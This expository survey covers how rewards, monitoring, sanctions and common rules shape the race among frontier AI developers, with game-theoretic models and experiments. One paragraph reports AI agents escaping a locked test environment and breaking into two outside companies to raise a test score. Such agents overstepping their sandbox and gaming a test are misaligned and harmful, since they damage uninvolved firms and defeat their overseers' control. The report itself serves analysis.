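# Changing the environment in which advanced AI is built: rewards, monitoring and sanctions

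## Why a safe design may not be the first one built

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work concerns how engineers train a model, how they test it and what they allow it to do. Other work examines what would lead a company or government to choose the safer of the systems it could build. Frontier developers make the decisions with the widest effects. These are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Money, rules, rivals, information and infrastructure shape their decisions and together make up the development context. Proposals to change that context include subsidies for safety research, chip tracking, reporting laws, fines and treaties.

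Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, separated the technical challenge of finding safe and beneficial designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them. Even if one laboratory published a complete method for building a safe system, a rival in a hurry could ignore it. No such method exists yet. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, listed 18 basic problems that stand in the way of assuring the safety of the systems behind today's chatbots.

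### Four premises

The case for changing the development context rests on four premises.

1. Several designs could reach the same capability, and the safe one costs more.
2. Several developers compete, each chooses its own design, and none sees clearly what the others choose.
3. The harm from a dangerous system falls on everyone, including people who neither built it nor bought it.
4. The harm may be irreversible once a single developer has acted.

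If all four hold, a developer that chooses the safe design pays its full cost but gets very little protection, because the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful. A remedy therefore has to apply to every developer.

The extra time, money or lost performance that a safe design requires is its safety cost. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of this cost in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A careful developer spends more on data, testing and research into social effects. It may accept worse performance, as when a self-driving car keeps to a lower speed, or give up revenue by declining to build a lucrative product such as a facial recognition system. It also loses time, which matters most in a race, a contest that rewards arriving first. The first company to market can lock in customers and get hold of scarce hardware, data and staff.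 Askell and colleagues conceded that this advantage may be weak in AI, because late entrants, who copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the regulations, often do better. They therefore presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. The size of the safety cost is also uncertain, and Anwar and colleagues listed the trade-off between safety and performance as a poorly understood problem.

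In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They believe the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories know the pressure at first hand, but they also have a reason to stress it, because believing that everyone else is racing makes it easier to justify racing themselves. The pressure does have a clear commercial source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

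Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrated the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A car that cannot stop in time endangers the driver who chose to buy it and also pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. The driver can punish the manufacturer by buying another make next time. Pedestrians have no similar influence, so the manufacturer gives their injuries less weight when it decides how much to spend on brakes. A company also can lose no more than it owns, so when a harm could be very large, it has little reason to consider the damage beyond that point.

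The benefits of safety work also go partly to people who didn't pay for it. A published method for making models safer is a public good, which everyone can use once it exists. Markets undersupply public goods because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit.

Ordinary product safety depends heavily on feedback. When a product fails, customers leave, courts award damages, and the next version is better. After an irreversible catastrophe, there may be no next version. Askell and colleagues concluded that if AI advanced in sudden leaps, measures that act before the harm, such as industry standards or international oversight, might work better than market reactions and lawsuits after it. They thought the same could be true if progress were very fast but not sudden. Very fast progress has become less hypothetical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic,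 wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, chiefly because AI now helps to build its successors.

### Ten careful developers

Even if each developer is likely to choose a safe design, the chance that at least one does not can be large. Suppose ten developers each choose the safe design with a probability of 95%, independently of one another. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one builds the dangerous design. To reduce that chance to 5%, each developer would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Developers also choose again with each generation of models, and at 95% reliability, the chance that at least one has built the dangerous design rises to about 64% after two generations.

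The word "independently" matters a good deal here. If the ten always chose alike, perhaps because they all answered to the same regulator, the chance of a dangerous system would be only 5%. If no two of them ever lapsed together, it would be 50%. Real developers watch each other, and the 95% would probably not hold still. As Askell and colleagues described the process, a company that cuts its safety work to gain speed pushes its rivals down the ranking, and this gives them a reason to cut theirs. (The 40% is the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, which is higher than the chance of a disaster, since a dangerous system may do no great harm.)

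The difficulty remains even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members care only about the common good, but where any member can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on personal judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group, because the outcome depends on the member who judges the step most favourably, and that member may be mistaken.

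### What rewards, monitoring and sanctions change

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone involved would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by defecting. Some of these problems benefit the public, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. A race to cut safety work is bad for the public because it also harms people outside the race.

Askell and colleagues analysed the problem with a two-player payoff table. The numbers below are invented and show one developer's payoffs.

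| | Rival builds the safe design | Rival builds the dangerous design |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds the safe design | 3 | 0 |
| Developer builds the dangerous design | 4 | 1 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival builds the safe design. On average, the safe design is worth 3p and the dangerous design is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. The dangerous design is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both developers build it. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had built the safe design. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' situation to it.

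Rewards can change a developer's choice by offsetting the extra cost of the safe design. In the table, a subsidy worth more than one point to any developer that builds safely is enough to reverse the choice.

Sanctions are penalties for breaking a rule: a fine, a ban on sales, a trade restriction or, between states, force. They weaken the premise that the harm falls on others, because they make the developer that caused it bear some of it. To change the developer's choice, the size of a sanction multiplied by the chance of getting caught must also exceed one point. If the fine is four points and the regulator detects one violation in five, the expected penalty is 0.8 points and the dangerous design is still the better choice for the developer. If the regulator detects one in three, the expected penalty rises to about 1.3 points, and the dangerous design is no longer the better choice.

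Monitoring weakens the premise that developers cannot see each other's choices. It makes sanctions credible, as the fine shows, but it achieves nothing by itself in this table, because the dangerous design is worth more at every value of p and learning what a rival will do would not change a developer's choice. Suppose instead that beating a careful rival with a dangerous system is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would have to live with what it had built. The dangerous design is then worth p + 1, and the safe one is better whenever p is above one half. Two developers in this position need only convince each other that they are likely to build the safe design. Verification, in which an outside party checks that a developer is doing what it reported or promised, could supply the evidence. Openness could therefore be enough if the second set of values is closer to the truth for frontier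 AI, but nobody knows whether it is, and under the first someone has to pay or punish developers.

Askell and colleagues used their general version of the table to identify five factors that help cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for an exploited cooperator, a small gain for the exploiter, and a large shared loss when everyone defects. Repetition also helps, because a player can respond to a betrayal in the next round, but this benefit disappears if progress is so rapid that there is effectively only one round.

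The three authors also listed incentives, including early outlines of many later proposals. Social incentives are praise and criticism. Economic incentives can come from governments, philanthropists, industry or consumers. Legal incentives are financial or heavier penalties for certain kinds of development. The authors added one incentive specific to AI, early access to the newest compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. They only sketched these incentives and did not test any of them.

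They answered the obvious objection that drug companies also profit from speed, yet do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard of safety for the whole industry. Regulation does this through a common rule, a limit that binds every competing developer at once. A company that obeys the rule does not lose ground to rivals that also obey it, as it would if it restrained itself alone.

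### Outside pressure and inner motives

Subsidies and fines influence developers from outside. Baum called such measures extrinsic and divided them into constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, and incentives, which make designs more or less attractive. Intrinsic measures aim to make developers want to build safe systems. They include social norms within the profession, messages from people researchers respect, and stigma against harmful work.

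Baum warned that an extrinsic measure can fail because of the reaction it provokes. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their pets generally succeed with little enforcement because most owners accept the rule. But a ban can backfire. Some people believe that a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, as a protest against censorship. Baum borrowed these examples from other fields because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how strong it is among AI researchers. Still, a rule that engineers consider stupid or hostile will need far more inspectors than one they would have followed anyway.

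Industry self-regulation can in turn depend on government regulation. Askell and colleagues compared two self-regulation schemes, Responsible Care in the American chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that, unlike Responsible Care, it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. Some of the top AI companies have chosen to follow shared safety practices, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence yet of what these achieve in the long run.

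### If safe systems sell better

A safe design may be profitable for the company that builds it. Customers dislike products that fail, and they may pay enough extra for a safe system to more than cover the cost of making it safe. If so, the first premise, that safety is a burden to the company, is false, and much of the case for intervention fails. Subsidies would pay companies for what they would do anyway, and badly drawn rules could slow useful work with no benefit.

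Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this reply at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to be the main reason people keep control of AI, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth deploying. Their chief example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a cautious culture, became the leader in safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of the difference in how these companies fared.

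Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a similar force in the market for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's own success also supports this side. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the commercial race.

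The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a sanction was part of what made safety a commercial advantage. A regulator revoked Cruise's licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor count that as a large part of the reason the company fell behind. They also list industries in which companies did race to the bottom, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and they credit regulation with ending such races by making companies bear the costs. Their recent counterexample is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and revenue never became aligned with the public good. Amodei also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

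A firm's incentive to make AI safe depends largely on which failures its customers can see. Buyers notice when a chatbot gives wrong advice. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found in an economic model that competition pushes the firms deploying AI to invest in preventing such errors, though the model provider may invest too little. The analysis doesn't cover catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident in setting those risks aside because they regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, as speculative. They expect that a system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and they worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it.

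An incident in July 2026 does not fit that picture well. Axios reported that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did suffer some loss, since it paused its own model training. But the agents were still being tested, and the companies they broke into had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

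## Two models of competing developers

The payoff table above used invented numbers. A model of a race has to derive its payoffs from factors such as the advantage a developer gains by skipping precautions, the number of its rivals and what it knows about them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the economists who took up the subject in 2026 still cite.

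### A race to build the first AI

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions then matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that skipped 30% of the precautions exposes everyone to a 30% chance of disaster.

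A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and when it is small, a team can overtake a more capable one by being a little more reckless.

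Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both set safety at 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation, since an organisation knows its resources but not how hard AI will be to build.) If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But it already had an even chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety, and so would its rival. The gain from a better chance of winning shrinks as safety falls, until at 0.5 it equals the loss from the added risk. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone.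 The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
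|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues thought outsiders could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weak teams gamble, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

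Surprisingly, information about who is ahead increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will skip precautions to stay ahead. This result does not carry over directly to monitoring, because verification is mostly about who is being careful. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. In later models firms can respond, and the effect of information changes.

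### Compute, knowledge and hazard

*Racing to the Precipice* places all the danger at the moment a developer finishes, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) spreads it over months. In Gan's paper, published in November, the race starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan took these milestones and several key numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August.

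Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the race to 1 at the end. Its speed depends on the compute that goes into capability research, which is the research share x times total compute K:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

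Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The factor φ(F) represents the help the lab gets from its own models and grows tenfold over the race.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against the current model and all later ones. When a lab spends the usual 5% of its compute on safety, S grows by 0.086 a month. The danger is multiplied by e^(−S), so about eight months of this work halve it. If a lab put all its compute into safety, halving the danger would still take about three months.

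The hazard, λ, is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

λ = e^(−S) × [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt]

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability around for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each further step, when nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Adding up λ over the whole race gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

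Delay therefore exposes the lab to h(F) for more months, but the lab also knows more about safety by the time it reaches the strongest models, where most of the danger lies. At the racing pace, one month of delay lowers H by about 0.08, because greater knowledge lowers it by 0.11 and longer exposure raises it by 0.03.

### Why each lab hurries

Gan's baseline has three labs, and a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its ordinary value, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times its ordinary value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning leadership. If all three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance, while a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance.

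Suppose the labs could take one more month. If they decide jointly, they lose only the monthly discount on money that arrives later, which is 0.25% of their value, because one of them will get the prize whenever they finish. They should accept the month if it lowers H by more than 0.0025. A lab that decides alone also loses 2.5% through worse odds of the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay affects only its own third of the hazard, so it gets a third of the benefit of a joint delay. It will accept the month only if a joint delay would lower H by more than about 0.083, which is 33 times the joint threshold.

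The prize and the shared harm both speed the labs up. Competing for the prize is a waste for the industry as a whole, since one lab can improve its odds only by worsening another's. The shared harm is an externality, but a narrower one than in the general case for intervention, because it covers only harm to other labs. Nobody in this model counts harm to the public, so even when the labs decide jointly, they act as a cartel protecting its own value. A government might choose a different pace.

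### What a common rule achieves

When the three labs race, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, the research share falls to 0.06%, the race takes 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 5.8%. That share is enough only because total compute doubles every six months and is nearly 3,000 times as large by the end. Investors might not keep paying for that growth through almost six years of restraint, a possibility the model does not include.

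| | Research share | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A rule on safety spending is much less effective on its own. If every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety but may still race, the probability of catastrophe is 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also follow a common rule on speed. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, whose voluntary audits leave each company free to set its own speed. The 53.6% is probably too high, though, because Gan left revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs. The racing labs therefore put the other 75% of their compute into capability research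 and leave none for customers, which no real company could afford.

A long delay may also be impossible if a foreign rival is close behind. With delay limited to 12 months, the best common research share still leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe. But that assumes the labs keep safety research at 5%, and the result depends heavily on how they use the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studied a single lab with the same limit. The lab first puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late, which by then takes only an eighth of its compute instead of half, and uses the rest for safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than in the baseline, but customers get nothing for at least the first two years.

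### One careful lab, and the number of labs

If one of the three labs drops to a research share of 0.06% by itself, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of that fall comes from removing one of three sources of danger, since the probability would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted.

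Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, they found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, competitors should slow down as well, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary value, and speed up when it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value. The case for leading by example therefore depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

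The two models agree more closely on the effect of adding competitors. In Gan's baseline, each added lab makes the others race harder, up to the limit set by their compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

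Even so, the case for having fewer labs is not settled. In an earlier model by one of the same three authors, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and any beyond that make the contest less reckless. In Gan's model, too, if each added lab brings its own full share of danger rather than dividing a fixed total, each lab may instead do less research as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, however.

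### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the race can also end without a speed limit if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All three labs then work from a single shared frontier. Extra research by one lab brings forward the arrival date for all three equally, so that lab's odds of winning the prize stay at one in three. The research also adds to the hazard of the shared frontier, rather than to that of only one frontier in three. Because it changes the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, the lab balances danger against delay as the industry would jointly. The average research share falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

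Publication turns capability research into a public good, so labs do less of it, which in this case is what they jointly want. The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning to enforcing a minimum level of safety research. Auditors often cannot tell safety work from capability work. But if companies have to publish whatever they do with the compute reserved for safety, a company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best code out of these experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems they build.

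Real releases fall short of Gan's ideal. A company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, which in the baseline multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25. A company that releases a finished model but keeps its training methods secret can still use its private research to get ahead. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan left out. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control, so it leaves out misuse by people who learn dangerous techniques from what the labs publish.

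Nothing in the result makes a lab publish, either. Once the others share everything, a lab that holds back its next finding regains a lead. Gan presents complete and immediate publication as a benchmark, so the result is not evidence that today's open models slow the race.

### How much the numbers can bear

The 75% is an input that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example", along with the 18 months and the three companies. The project said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of the race and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan then set the strength of the contest for the prize at the value that makes racing labs choose a 50% research share. The model therefore describes how the outcome would change under a different rule or prize, but does not predict the race itself.

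Gan also ran a case in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. A common rule then lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, produces the 50% research share, because labs would exceed that share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These should be lower than estimates for a full-speed race, because they do not assume one. But the calibration does not work for anyone who thinks the probability is about that low even in such a race.

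The share of the added risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% in the case with the lower full-speed risk. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

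The assumption that speed wins the prize is as questionable as the 75%. If a head start counts for half as much, labs choose a research share of 8% and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Askell and colleagues had a similar doubt about the value of arriving first.

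The calibration also fails if the full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, and the median forecasts Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months. In a short race, each month is so dangerous that finishing sooner greatly reduces exposure to the danger, so a 50% share is no longer a stable choice. If the contest stays at its original strength, labs in a 9-month or 12-month race put 95% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 77% to 79%. The general conclusion that labs race too fast therefore still holds, but the particular numbers do not.

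More basically, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumed, racing labs again go to 95% and the probability of catastrophe is 89%. At half the assumed productivity, the calculations produced no equilibrium in which all the labs make the same choice.

### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while watching each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Without government involvement, the outcome depends mainly on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate,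 they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

In one numerical example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profits rise by 2 for each unit of its own progress and fall by 1 for each unit of its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace becomes possible once the hazard from racing reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and unconditional racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. Between those values, the game resembles the second set of payoffs in the earlier table, where each developer builds safely if it believes its rival will. *Racing to Ruin* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a similar position in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor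 paused too.

The two models differ on how better safety research would affect the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The research is still worth having in both models, but a subsidy for it might provide less protection than its backers expect.

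Fudenberg and Koh also differ from *Racing to the Precipice* on what happens when firms know about each other's progress. A firm that can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can then survive only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten this delay. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing who was ahead made matters worse because the teams had only one move. When firms can still respond to each other, the same knowledge is useful because the prospect of a response deters cheating. The value of monitoring therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances. If one firm could win before its rivals had time to react, the older model would be the better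 guide.

Transparency has limits even when there is time to respond. When the danger is low, no amount of transparency will stop the two firms from racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a decision to stop is permanent, each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and both keep racing while they wait.

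## Rewards and punishments in simulated and laboratory races

The developers in the models above calculate their best move, but companies also copy competitors that seem to be doing well. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models a race based on this kind of imitation, in which developers can also reward or punish each other. One of the paper's authors later helped run a short version of the race in which people played for money.

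### How strategies spread

A population of 100 developers races in pairs. Each developer either takes safety precautions in every round or never takes them. A safe developer advances one step a round and pays a cost of 1, while an unsafe one advances 1.5 steps and pays nothing. Each round the pair divides an income of 4 in proportion to speed, and the first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000. With probability p, an unsafe winner has a disaster in which it loses everything but harms no one else.

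If p is 60%, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma.

From time to time, a developer compares its payoff with another's. If the other earns d more, the first copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β sets how strongly a higher payoff encourages copying. At β = 0.01, a difference of 50 gives a 62% chance of copying. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good. The model's result is the long-run share of time the population spends on each strategy.

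Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the unsafe speed. At s = 1.5 the threshold is 33%. But imitation favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. The 3 arises because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, whereas a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. When p is between 33% and 78%, the population therefore ends up mostly unsafe, although everyone in it would prefer it to be mostly safe.

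When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the developers are better off taking it, and Han and colleagues regard this as the best outcome for society too. But society in the model consists only of developers, so the level of risk worth accepting would be lower if a disaster also hurt outsiders.

Retaliation does not help here, because a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move is already half a step behind when it reacts, which is enough to lose the prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could deter each other because they had time to respond before anyone won.

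### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

In Han and colleagues' model, rewards and punishments change a developer's speed. A punisher is a safe developer that slows any rival that skipped precautions in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it somewhat.

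Suppose punishing costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the offender. If each loses at least 1.5 steps a round, neither can finish. Punishers then have the advantage over unsafe developers whenever p is above 33%, which covers the whole range where safety needs help. If each loses a smaller amount a, the threshold is

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), with r = (W − a)/(s − a)

where W is the 100 steps needed to win and r is the number of rounds the race now takes. Taking away three quarters of the offender's speed puts the threshold at about 56%, compared with 78% without punishment. The punisher's own project goes slightly backwards in the process. In most models of cooperation, punishment has to be cheap for the punisher to do any good. Here even ruinous punishment can work, because it keeps the offender from the prize.

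The improvement doesn't last, however. Once the unsafe developers have gone, punishers earn exactly as much as safe developers that never punish, so the number of punishers drifts randomly. When few punishers are left, unsafe developers can return.

When punishment is severe but burdens the punisher little, it suppresses fast development even at risks below 33%, where all the developers would have preferred speed. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but that judgement again depends on leaving out the effects on the public.

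Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the rewarder loses. Rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers when the risk exceeds 1 − (1 + gain − loss)/(3s). This threshold is 78% when the gain equals the loss, and falls to 44% when the recipient gains 3 steps and the rewarder loses 1.5. Rewarders also never become common, because ordinary safe developers accept their help and give none. They can still push out unsafe developers and make room for ordinary safe ones, but unsafe developers later displace those in turn. Punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except when the reward is large and the gain is much greater than the loss. Rewards do no harm when the risk is low, however, so Han and colleagues favour them when nobody knows how large the risk is, and favour punishment when the risk is clearly high.

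Rewards are weak in this model because the competitors have to pay for them. A government isn't in the race, so it can reward safety without falling behind.

Han and colleagues added a chance that unsafe developers would be caught and lose their payoff for that round, but this did not change their conclusions. Developers earn at most 4 per round, while the prize is 10,000, so a penalty based on current income hardly matters to a developer that expects to win.

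*Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users, who decide whether to adopt a system and how closely to monitor it. In this evolutionary model, developers tend to build safely when monitoring requires few resources and punishment is meaningful. When either condition fails, they move towards unsafe systems. Users then stop adopting AI or, more worryingly, keep adopting unsafe systems.

### Punishing only broken promises

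A regulator that does not know p cannot tell whether punishment would help or backfire. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to avoid this problem by punishing only developers that break a promise to be safe. Developers that refuse to promise are not punished, but a developer that is willing to promise will drop its own precautions when its rival refuses, so refusing does not make the race easy to win.

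In the simulations, developers mostly go fast and refuse to make a promise when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, they mostly promise and keep their word, and for most strengths of punishment there is less unsafe development than with punishment alone. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution does the punishing. If punishment is weak, some developers promise and then cheat.

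The scheme relies on a threat to race without precautions, which is tolerable in a model where a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. But if a disaster would harm everyone, carrying out the threat would increase the danger the promise was meant to reduce.

### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously, then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

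Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 points against a rival that chose Safe and 2 against one that chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.

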